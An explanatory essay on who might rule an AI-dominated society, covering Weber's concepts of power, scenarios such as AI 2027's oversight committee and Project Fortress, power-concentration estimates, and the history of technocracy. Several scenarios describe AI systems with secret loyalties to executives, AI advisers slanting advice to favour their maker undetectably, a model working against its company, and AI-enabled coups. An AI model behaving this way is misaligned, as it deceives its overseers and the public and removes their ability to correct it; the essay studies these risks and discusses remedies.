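# Who would govern a society dominated by advanced AI: rule by experts, the co-optation of elites and lasting inequality

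## What does it mean to govern a society that runs on AI?

Governing a society means making decisions that bind everyone in it and getting people to carry them out. So far this has taken many people, including clerks who process claims, inspectors who collect taxes, engineers who keep the power on, and soldiers and police who deal with those who refuse. Any of them can work slowly, resign, leak or disobey, and rulers of every kind have had to take that into account. A society runs on AI when machines do most of this work and most of the other work that people are now paid to do. In some forecasts of such a society, machines end up in charge, and in others there is plenty for everyone. In a third kind, a small group of people gives the orders, and most of the rest live on wages or state payments and have little say.

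By December 2026, AI already does much of the work that people do at a computer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable public model for technical work, describes a system that can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and direct more than a thousand subordinate AI agents. The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, up from 17.9% for the previous version. OpenAI lists more routine tasks for GPT-6 Astra, its September model, such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and testing software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the successor in November. Google is the other leading company. Its Gemini 4 Carbon came first for the week of 16 to 22 November in Arena, which ranks models by users' blind votes and so measures preference more than ability, as the Chinese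 technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model came 22nd. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had the three American companies nearly level in October on an index of general capability, and put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

None of these systems is yet advanced AI, which means AI able to do most of the work that people now do for pay, including administration, research and security. The research group Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own staff's tasks, from graphic design to planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When Hong (2026) repeated the test with six newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, none met the standard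 that Epoch sets for its employees. Both results come from one small employer with demanding standards.

The more common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but people use it for quite different things. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes that the company has reached it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, takes it to mean AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. This definition deliberately leaves out physical work and dealings with other people, which are a large part of government. A ruler with AGI in Mollick's sense could dismiss most of the ministry's analysts but would still need human guards. The term "advanced AI" also includes AI that could do the guards' work.

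A society can depend on AI systems for almost everything while people still give the orders. Oil pays for most of what the Saudi state does, but people govern the country. The comparison has limits, since oil cannot plan or give advice, but it shows that who governs a society is a separate question from what does its work. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes this point with a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gains supreme executive power over the United States. Most viewers take the yogurt to represent AI. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, suggests that it could instead represent a human elite that gains new forms of power from the AI revolution, and asks who will control the people who control the AI. Carvalho treats the catastrophic version of such elite control as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but bad enough to plan for.

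### Office and power

Formal office is a post that carries a legal right to decide. Effective power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants even against resistance, whatever office one holds. The idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), who defined power in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* as the probability that an actor can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever makes this probable. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, applies this definition to AI almost unchanged.

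Office and power usually go together, because clerks and soldiers obey whoever holds the office. But an office can also survive after losing all its power. Every British bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

Weber also distinguished authority from influence. A big bank that can push smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but in Weber's scheme it has no authority, because the smaller banks are acting in their own interests. It would have authority if its managers could give the other banks orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contained. Weber admitted that the line is hard to draw in practice, since there are many steps between mere debt and debt slavery. A company that supplies a government with its AI starts with only influence. How close it could come to having authority depends on whether the government could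 switch to another supplier.

Suppose a parliament has to vote on a new tax code of several thousand pages. The finance ministry's AI wrote it and also estimated who would gain and who would lose. Members have four days before the vote. They ask their own AI assistants about the code, but these run on models from the same company. The code becomes law, and no court would doubt its validity. Yet the members could not tell which clauses their voters would have objected to, so no dispute arose. Weber's definition does not quite fit this case, because it starts from an actor with a will of his own, and a member who cannot assess a text hardly has a will about it. Whoever sets the drafting system's goals gets the outcome without meeting any resistance. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this problem in an imaginary council where some members'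 AI systems draft most of the proposals and also evaluate the options.

Members of parliament have never read everything they vote on, and they have managed because their advisers disagree with each other. The opposition has its own economists, an audit office checks the figures, and lobbyists on each side point out what the other side has hidden. These checks are lost when all the advice comes from a single source. As one remedy, 80,000 Hours proposes giving legislatures and auditors access to the best AI systems even where general release would be unsafe. This would help only if somebody could also check that the systems work for the parliament and not for their maker. Even a parliament that doesn't understand what it is voting on can reject the whole text, refuse the budget or dismiss the minister, as long as officials and soldiers treat its votes as binding.

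### Who might rule

There are six main candidates for effective power over a society that runs on AI.

- An elected government, which would use AI roughly as it uses its civil service now. It starts with the law, the police and the power to tax.
- A single head of government, who rules through AI systems and goes around the ministers and generals on whom earlier leaders depended. 80,000 Hours describes one way to get there, in which a military trains its AI systems to be loyal to an official when they ought to be loyal to the law.
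- The leaders of AI companies. They already decide who may use what: security teams have to apply to Anthropic for the advanced cyber capabilities of its Mythos 5.2 model. Carvalho imagines firms of this kind inflicting the equivalent of a national strike on a country by cutting off its access.
- A joint committee of officials and executives. Carvalho expects that worries about national security could turn the largest AI firms into public-private partnerships inside the security state, and a committee of this sort would be the natural way to run them.
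- A class of capital owners, who hold the shares, the data centres and the land. They have no common seat and no chairman, and would rule, if at all, by influence: through investment, donations and the threat to take their money elsewhere.
- AI systems themselves, if they came to pursue goals that no person had given them and nobody could correct them.

The last of these has a large literature on how to align and control AI, and this report is about the human candidates. 80,000 Hours points out, though, that a government of AI systems could keep serving a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and it is hard to say whether that would count as human rule.

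The human candidates overlap and, for now, constrain one another. Anthropic sells its models partly through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs. Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. So a company can have one of the best models and still depend on several others to run it. Governments can bind all these companies by law, at least within their own borders, and the two sides have already clashed. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot.

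A measure that makes it harder for one group to seize power may help another group do so. According to 80,000 Hours, closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for executives to seize power and might make it easier for officials. But most people who are powerful today would lose if one small group took everything, so they have a reason to stop each other.

### Rulers and ruled

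The elite are the few whose wealth, office or expertise gives them far more influence over public decisions than an ordinary citizen. A central bank governor on a modest salary belongs to the elite, while a lottery winner with no interest in politics probably does not. The working class are the people who own little capital and depend on wages, or on transfers such as pensions and unemployment benefit when they stop earning. This includes both a warehouse picker and an accountant with a mortgage and few savings. They remain working class even if a machine takes over their job and a monthly payment from the state replaces their salary.

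Oligarchy is rule by a small group whose power usually rests on wealth, and it can be open or hidden. Venice was openly an oligarchy for five centuries after 1297, when a circle of rich families largely closed the city's Great Council to newcomers. In a hidden oligarchy, elections continue, but the same four magnates might finance every party that could win.

Technocracy is government in which unelected experts make the main decisions. Italy came close to it in November 2011, when the economist Mario Monti formed a cabinet without party politicians, though parliament had to approve the cabinet and could have removed it. In a society that runs on AI, the expert may become an AI-aided administrator, an official who governs largely through AI systems that analyse, draft, decide or enforce. The founder of an AI company who sits on a governing committee can be both a technocrat and an oligarch,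 having both a claim to expertise and a fortune.

Rulers who cannot crush potential opponents, or would rather not, can try to co-opt them by giving them posts, income or influence, so that they have reason to defend the existing order. The party that held Mexico's presidency from 1929 to 2000 gave union leaders seats in Congress, and the leaders helped keep their members in line. In a society dominated by AI, rulers might give shares in an AI company to a general who could otherwise lead a coup.

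A government has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy if people believe it does. It can have either without the other. If a mayor rigs an election and nobody ever notices, people accept a mayor who has no right to rule. The reverse happens when a mayor wins honestly but most of the city thinks the count was crooked. AI that is good at persuasion could greatly increase people's acceptance of a government, but whether it could help give that government the right to rule is a separate question.

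Weber wrote only about acceptance, and sorted the claims rulers make into those based on law, tradition or charisma. Charisma here means followers' devotion to a person they credit with exceptional gifts. An administrator who governs under a statute would appeal to law. An admired company founder might appeal to charisma, which tends to fade if followers stop benefiting from the leader's success. Obedience alone is poor evidence of acceptance, since people also obey out of opportunism or because they have no alternative. Weber even allowed that rulers can drop the pretence of a claim when their subjects are powerless and their staff, such as bodyguards or praetorians, share their interests. Reliable AI systems in the staff's role would make this position easier to reach.

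Whichever candidate prevails, three questions remain about how the society is governed. The first is who actually holds power, regardless of what the constitution says. The second is whose support those people need. Weber thought that ruling any considerable number of people normally requires a staff, and that a staff held together by material advantage alone is relatively unstable, so even dictators have had to keep some people loyal. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI could weaken that dependence for both heads of state and company leaders. The third question is who gets what, and people could receive a lot even if very few hold power. 80,000 Hours allows that people without any political power might live better than the richest do today, if the powerful chose to let them.

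## What do the scenarios of rule by a small group describe?

Several researchers have described in detail how a few people could come to rule a society that runs on AI. Most assume superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at practically every mental task. The scenarios about committees and councils also assume that engineers have solved alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend, whoever those people are.

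### A committee that controls the AI

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain through two alternative endings: a "race" ending in which AI kills everyone, and a "slowdown" ending in which people stay in control. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They found the slowdown harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point. They recommend neither ending.

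The White House sets up the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and officials, in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. A month later the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the main projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The rival chief executives are co-opted, as they go along with it in return for concessions that include a place in the project. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

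The committee members control a document called the Spec, which sets out the goals and rules that OpenBrain trains its models to follow. The full committee must approve any change to it. Members can also read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help in a plot against the others. These rules protect the members from one another but do much less to protect people outside the committee.

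Elections continue, and before the presidential election of 2028 the members argue over who may use the AI as a campaign adviser. They settle on equal access for both major parties, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might go to the press. The vice president trails badly in March but wins easily in November. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the election mostly fair. However, in May OpenBrain releases a superhuman model to the public with instructions to improve people's feelings about AI, and over the summer the AI systems negotiate a popular treaty with China. Both events help the governing party, and giving both campaigns the same AI adviser doesn't offset that. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI, but the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this.

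Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. By 2029 some people have makeshift government jobs, others live on a generous basic income, and poverty is disappearing even in developing countries. Inequality still soars. Billionaires become trillionaires, and an ordinary person is even less likely than before to own a penthouse in Manhattan. Yet great wealth doesn't guarantee effective power. Even the richest investor ranks below the small committee that controls the AI, so a trillionaire without a seat on it is closer to a comfortable subject than to an oligarch.

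*AI 2027* suggests that this arrangement probably could not last. Sooner or later the public would understand how much power the committee had and demand it back, and the committee would have to give up that power or subvert democracy. A split committee might well give it up, because Congress could then side with one faction and would not face a united army of AI systems. Members with crimes to hide would have a reason to keep power, since a superintelligent investigator working for someone else might expose them. *AI 2027* treats both outcomes as plausible, although a short summary by the same authors calls this ending a "committee takeover".

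### A company inside the council

Rose Hadshar tells a darker story about a similar body in an article on extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. This sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Competitors, some of them in China, follow within months. The US government responds with Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

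By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions on military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with another company, Paradox AI, because the merged company would control 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The proposal is quietly dropped after economic models produced for the council predict that blocking the merger would wreck the economy and let China overtake the US. The council's AI systems, all built by Apex, have been slanting their advice towards Apex's interests, and less advanced models can't detect it. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger, most of which come from Apex or Paradox, are told that it serves the national interest.

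By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. If the United States started with about a quarter of world output, it would now have half. Apex and Paradox executives could take over the council openly but don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and determine what the other members see.

Apex has only three of the nine seats, two short of a majority, so its power comes from being the only source of information, like the finance ministry's AI in the tax code example above. The logs that everyone can read in *AI 2027* are meant to prevent something like this, but they would help only if a reader could recognise biased advice. *AI 2027* is more hopeful on this point because its first safer model reasons in plain English, which makes hidden loyalties much harder to disguise. But by early 2028 people can no longer follow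 the newest model's reasoning and depend on an older model to check it. If the older model were disloyal too, the committee would be in the same position as Project Fortress.

### Elections about handouts

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a society that still holds elections, but in which the parties fight over handouts while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. A small group could rule in this way without a secret council, an emergency or a coup, and there would be no single day on which democracy ended.

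The process starts with government revenue. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because healthy, educated people work more and pay more tax. If automation ends this dependence and AI companies provide nearly all the revenue, ministers have more reason to listen to the companies than to voters. Lobbying and misinformation distort the vote further. *AI 2027* describes a model that predicts it could advance civilisation by decades within a year or two if the government deployed it freely in the economy and the military. At that speed, a president elected for four years would take decisions that voters had never heard of on election day, and many of them would be irreversible by the next election.

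Such elections could still matter. If most households lived on state payments, a vote on the size of those payments would decide most people's income, which is more than many elections decide today. The oligarchs might tolerate such votes as a cheap way to keep the peace. But they would also decide where to invest, and therefore how much there was to tax, so voters could divide the budget without having much say over its size or the sort of economy that produced it.

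### Influence that nobody seizes

A fourth scenario doesn't require anyone to want power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, though imperfectly. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which helps keep them serving people even when nobody is steering. A shop stocks coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. This second kind of influence is easy to miss because every society so far has had it.

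AI then becomes the better or cheaper choice for one role after another. Firms whose managers check every decision lose business to firms that let AI decide. Students stop training for jobs that machines will soon do, which leaves employers even more dependent on machines. Companies that profit from replacing people spend some of the profit on changing laws and opinions, and the new laws help them replace more people. Each step can make sense for whoever takes it, but strikes become less effective, and consumers have less influence as their share of spending falls.

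Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than now on investments or a basic income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford even necessities, although the economy is rich. The researchers think absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction.

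For a while this society would look like an oligarchy, because owners and senior officials would be the last people with influence. Their position would be weaker than it looked, because a chief executive who overrules the AI's investment plan risks losing to one who doesn't. After enough of these losses, the remaining chief executives would still hold office but have little power. One objection is that the owners could order the AI to do something else. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the work may be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee. This is convincing for details such as the choice of a supplier, but less so for a big decision such as whether to pay a dividend, which a board can make without understanding all the work behind it.

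The table compares the four scenarios.

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Project Fortress | Oligarchy with elections | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 10 to 20 executives and officials | Formally a council of nine; in practice the executives of two companies | A few oligarchs on foreign policy and investment; elected politicians on handouts | At first owners and officials, later mostly AI systems |
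| What elites receive | Committee seats for rival executives; vast gains for investors | The best AI tools for people connected to the council or the companies | Control of investment and a government that caters to them | Income from capital, with less and less control |
| What workers receive | Makeshift jobs or a generous basic income | Rising unemployment; the council decides on redistribution | Handouts whose size depends on elections | Comfort in the mild version, destitution in the severe one |
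| What is left of voting | A mostly fair presidential election that doesn't decide who controls the AI | A president remains but cannot stop a merger; Hadshar doesn't describe elections | Regular elections on a narrow range of questions | Votes continue but have less and less effect |
| Assumption that carries the story | Aligned superintelligence answers to one committee | Nobody outside the companies can detect biased AI advice | The state no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes | Competition punishes anyone who keeps people in charge |

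### Power grabs, wealth and public understanding

Hadshar groups the routes to extreme concentration into three dynamics. The first is the power grab, in which somebody uses AI to seize an existing institution. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, partly because they need many helpers, who may refuse. An army of machines could remove that obstacle. The machines might openly obey one official or secretly obey whoever trained them, or a hostile power might hack them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) adds that a few people might have exclusive access to the AI capabilities most useful in a coup, leaving everyone else without an equally good defence.

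An executive could order the current model to make its successor secretly obedient to the executive, and each later model could do the same to the next without further effort from the executive. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if the Spec told the AI to obey the chief executive, such an order would probably be legal. They also give the best reason to think a power grab is avoidable, which is that engineers who could make AI loyal to a person could very likely make it loyal to the law. They suggest training models to refuse any secret change to their successors' goals, and rigorously testing whether military systems would join a coup. Hadshar wants outside audits for hidden loyalties. All of this has to happen before machines replace soldiers, while people who might object are still able to.

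The second dynamic is wealth. Besides making voters economically unnecessary, AI could allow one country or company to outgrow everyone else. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, so that the ratio of its output to everyone else's is 1 to 3. If it grows at a rate *g* while the rest grow at *h*, this ratio grows by a factor of (1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*) every year. The country has 99% of world output once the ratio reaches 99 to 1. With growth of 30% a year at home and 3% elsewhere, that takes about 24 years. If its economy doubled every year, it would take less than nine. The country would have to keep its technology to itself the whole time, while everyone else had every reason to copy, buy or steal it. Hadshar also considers a leader who claims the resources of outer space first, and regards all these routes as quite speculative.

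The third dynamic is what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, in which most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together against it. Companies and governments may hide what their AI can do. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best models to follow. AI advisers may favour their makers, deliberately or because of the way they were trained. A rich company could also run a separate persuasion campaign for each member of Congress, with an offer of help at the next election. *AI 2027* describes a mild case, in which citizens carry a superintelligent adviser on their phones that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". Hadshar's list of remedies includes protecting whistleblowers and requiring disclosure of AI capabilities and of the rules that models follow.

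Hadshar doubts that interference with public understanding would be enough by itself, but thinks each dynamic strengthens the others. In Project Fortress, Apex uses its control of information to get the merger through, and the merger gives it more wealth and more control of information. Specialists disagree about which dynamic matters most. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the article, Hadshar writes that some mainly fear a company head, some a head of state, and others worry more about economic forces that would favour a few people whether or not those people sought power. Hadshar therefore asks readers not to treat the article as a consensus view.

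### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published in late November under the pseudonym nonplus, gives a roughly 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people ends up in control of the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment. A person who gave those two conditions together a 60% chance, and otherwise agreed, would put the chance of reaching this outcome in this way at about 14%.

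Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company head alone add up to about 8%. They are lower mainly because officials in the company's own government can notice that it is growing too strong and stop it. An autocrat already commands the police and the army, and a democratic head of government who works with a company can give it protection it would otherwise lack.

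Project Fortress is hard to classify in this scheme. The government sets up the council, but company executives end up in control because the government cannot see what the company is doing. Whether 8% is too low therefore depends a good deal on how well officials could judge a company while relying on its systems for information.

The figures are mostly judgement. According to nonplus, they have wide ranges and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can expose inconsistencies in someone's beliefs, but it adds no outside evidence. Small changes in its inputs can also change the result a lot. If a route had four steps and each had a 50% chance, given the ones before, the whole route would have a chance of about 6%. At 60% per step, it would be about 13%, and few people can tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance for an event without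 precedent. The ranking of the routes probably deserves more trust than the total, because it rests on the visible fact that governments have armies and companies don't.

The 23% figure is one person's estimate, and it covers only rule by fewer than 25 people. That would include the committee in *AI 2027* and the council in Project Fortress if they kept control, but not an oligarchy of 300 families or gradual disempowerment, in which eventually no person is in control. The chance that most people lose their say could therefore be a good deal higher than 23%.

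### What could keep power spread

Competition between developers is one obstacle to all of this. The three leading American companies were nearly level in October, and Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that they have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI speeds up research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's most advanced model before the slowdown makes research on algorithms 70 times faster, and the Chinese competitor is two months behind. At that speed, two months would cover nearly twelve years of ordinary progress.

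Such a lead need not last. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves expect diminishing returns. In one of their examples, research at 100 times the normal speed uses up five to ten years' worth of discoveries in 18 to 37 days and then levels off. A competitor two months behind on the same path would level off two months later. The leader would therefore have a huge advantage for weeks. That is long enough to copy software into a government's computers, but building a robot army would take longer. Even in *AI 2027*, the factories need months.

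In both committee stories, the government closes or absorbs the American competitors because it is afraid of China, not because they have lost the race. Competition protects the public only as long as the state permits it, and the state is most likely to end it in an emergency. Keeping several companies level also gives each of them less time to make its AI safe. Cotra is more interested in two other remedies. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. Both need an outside party to check compliance.

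Cheap access could also help ordinary citizens check what politicians say. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes one future in which they use AI agents to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with what the politicians said before, a job that now takes time and expertise. This would directly weaken Hadshar's third dynamic. It works best if people can choose among advisers from independent makers, which the citizens in Project Fortress mostly could not. Its value also depends on how far public models lag behind the ones companies keep for themselves.

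Progress might also be slower than these scenarios assume. The first possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is that not much happens, as bottlenecks hold AI back, competitors catch up, and existing governments cope. Governments could also slow progress deliberately. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group behind *AI 2027* proposed an international agreement in July 2026 under which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly while the United States and China verified the slowdown. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of the single year it might otherwise take. Ten years would include at least two American presidential elections, while *AI 2027* has none in the roughly six months between the committee's first vote and superintelligence.

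These obstacles would hinder a committee much more than gradual disempowerment, which needs no sudden leap in ability. Competition drives that process, because each company and country hands decisions to AI for fear that others will do so first. A single ruling committee could at least stop without falling behind a rival. Slower progress would give people more time to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for using that time.

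## Would experts and AI-aided administrators govern well?

In *AI 2027*, the vice president argues that a few people who understand the technology would do better than the elected amateurs in Congress. Writers have made the same argument about factories, railways and power stations for two hundred years.

### From Saint-Simon to the meritocracy

In 1819 the French nobleman Henri de Saint-Simon asked readers to imagine that France had lost its three thousand best scientists, artists, bankers, engineers and farmers. He thought the country would need at least a generation to recover. If it lost thirty thousand princes, ministers, bishops and rich landowners instead, he argued, people would grieve but the state would run as before. Saint-Simon wanted engineers and artists to propose public works, scientists to examine the proposals, and heads of industry to carry them out. Owners who ran something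 productive would rule, while those who lived on rents would lose their influence. He counted workers as productive too, but their employers would lead them.

In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that owners hold back production to keep prices up, and that the engineers who run industry could take it over in a "soviet of technicians". Absentee owners would lose their claims. Workers in transport and mining would have to support the change but would have little part in running industry afterwards. Veblen thought engineers were too comfortable to try this soon.

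Howard Scott, who had known Veblen, led the American Technocracy movement, which was briefly famous in the winter of 1932–33. It proposed that engineers run North America as a single unit and replace money with certificates for equal shares of the energy it produced. The certificates would expire so that nobody could build up a fortune, and the existing owners would lose their property. People would work four hours a day from the age of 25 to 45 and then retire on the same income. The excitement faded within months, partly because newspapers found that Scott had exaggerated his engineering credentials, which illustrates that people who hand power to experts need to be able to tell who is one.

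James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, thought that rule by experts was already arriving. According to Orwell's summary in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, Burnham argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that business executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers, whom he grouped together as "managers", would eliminate the capitalists, crush the working class and keep all power and economic privilege for themselves. They would abolish private property without establishing common ownership.

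Orwell found this plausible as a description of the Soviet Union and then checked Burnham's predictions. Burnham had expected Germany to win the war, leaving the Soviet Union alone until Britain fell and then defeating the Soviets too. By early 1945 he thought the Soviet Union was on its way to conquering all of Eurasia. Each time, he predicted that whoever was winning would go on winning. In *The Theory of the Managerial Revolution*, Burnham (1941) had himself remarked that nobody foresaw the upheavals of the previous decade.

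Orwell argued that Germany lost the war largely because of the undemocratic structure that Burnham admired. Burnham had partly conceded this in a second book, where he accepted that free speech might have saved the Germans from some of their worst strategic mistakes. But Orwell was wrong about most of the West when he called capitalism "obviously doomed". The shareholders whom Burnham dismissed as future rulers are now among those who might hold power in a society dominated by advanced AI.

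*The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire by the British sociologist Michael Young, imagines a society in which rule by experts works. Its narrator, an expert on society, writes from the Britain of 2034, where tests of intelligence and effort decide who governs. Old families can no longer buy positions for dull children. The working class loses its leaders because schools pick out and promote its clever children, and many people replaced by machines become domestic servants. The rulers stop hearing complaints because everyone who could have expressed them well has joined the rulers. The narrator expects little to come of a planned protest, but a footnote reports that he died in it.

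### What experts do better

Experts know things that ministers don't, and they can keep working on a problem after a parliament ends. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call the second advantage stewardship. Courts rule only on the cases brought to them and legislatures are short-sighted, so long-term planning falls to civil servants, who keep their jobs when governments change. People complain that the civil service is slow, but its slowness also keeps policy steadier when a government keeps changing course.

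Elections do push politicians towards spending that voters notice, and an official who never faces voters is freer to spend on precautions such as flood walls. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending in American counties with later votes for president. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage.

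The clearest evidence for appointing experts comes from narrow jobs. Some Californian cities elect their treasurer and others appoint one. Whalley (2013), in *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers*, used local referendums on switching to appointment to separate its effect from other differences between cities, and found that appointed treasurers cut the cost of borrowing by 13 to 23%. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7 and 9% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain. Growth was no worse where central banks were independent. The link between independence and low inflation is only a correlation, and a public that hates inflation may cause both.

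Whole cabinets of experts are harder to judge. McDonnell and Valbruzzi (2014), in *Defining and Classifying Technocrat-Led and Technocratic Governments*, counted 24 governments led by technocrats in the 27 countries of the EU between 1945 and June 2013. Parliaments usually turn to such governments in a crisis or after a coalition has collapsed, so any difference between their results and those of ordinary cabinets would mostly reflect those circumstances.

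Mario Monti's expert government in Italy had both successes and failures. The extra interest Italy paid on ten-year debt compared with Germany peaked at over 5.5 percentage points days before Monti took office in November 2011. It fell below 3 points by March, rose above 5 again in July, and came down for longer only after the head of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Within weeks of taking office, Monti also raised the pension age, which party governments had put off for years. The reform left people who had already agreed to leave their jobs with neither a wage nor a pension. The labour minister, an economics professor who specialised in pensions, put their number at 65,000, while the state pensions agency counted about 390,000.

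General education is a poor substitute for specific expertise. In *What Good Is a College Degree?*, Carnes and Lupu (2016) found that politicians with degrees did no better than those without. They looked at national leaders since 1875, close elections to the US Congress and audits of Brazilian mayors.

AI could give any administration a great deal more knowledge, but it would not necessarily make anyone plan further ahead. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that systems which rank problems by the attention they attract would keep moving staff and money to the latest crisis, until nobody was left who could plan. The argument rests on theory and a simulation, without empirical data. It does draw attention to the goal people give an AI model, which matters more than the model's ability.

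### What planners cannot know

The best-known argument against rule by experts is that they lack information, however clever they are. Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, gave the example of a planner deciding whether to build a railway and by which route. Each route uses a different mix of steel, labour, land and machines, and prices make it possible to compare the routes' total costs. If the state owns all the steelworks and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no real prices and the planner has to guess.

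Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained how prices convey information. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why the price rose. Each manufacturer knows things that no ministry does, such as which customer would accept a different metal, and can act on this knowledge without reporting it to anyone.

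The Polish economist Oskar Lange had already proposed a way round Mises in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37). A planning board would announce a price for each good, see how much factories offered and how much users wanted, and then correct it:

new price = old price + *k* × (quantity demanded − quantity supplied)

Here *k* is a small positive number that sets how strongly the board reacts. If people want 1,200 pairs of boots at a price of 50, factories make 1,000, and *k* is 0.02, the board raises the price by 4. Repeated corrections should bring supply and demand together, much as a market does. Households would still choose what to buy and where to work. Hayek objected that no board could adjust prices fast enough for goods that differ from one town and one day to the next. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange answered that a computer could solve the equations in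 less than a second, and he called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

Lange was too optimistic in 1967, but computing power is now the smallest part of the problem. The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct Soviet products at 12 million. Solving *n* linear equations by ordinary elimination takes about ⅔*n*³ steps, or about 1.2 × 10²¹ with one equation for each product. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about twenty minutes. If the planner treats the same product in a thousand places as a thousand products, the time grows a billionfold, to some 36,000 years. However, most products don't depend on most others, and better methods use this to skip nearly all of the steps.

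Getting true figures into the computer is harder. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce, because a good result one year meant a higher target the next. With AI, the machines that run a factory could report its real capacity, and the know-how that foremen could never write down would already be in the software. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could therefore shift decisions from the people on the spot to the centre. But processing and transmitting data would still be bottlenecks. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the world generates data faster than it can process them, and that its capacity to transmit them has grown even more slowly.

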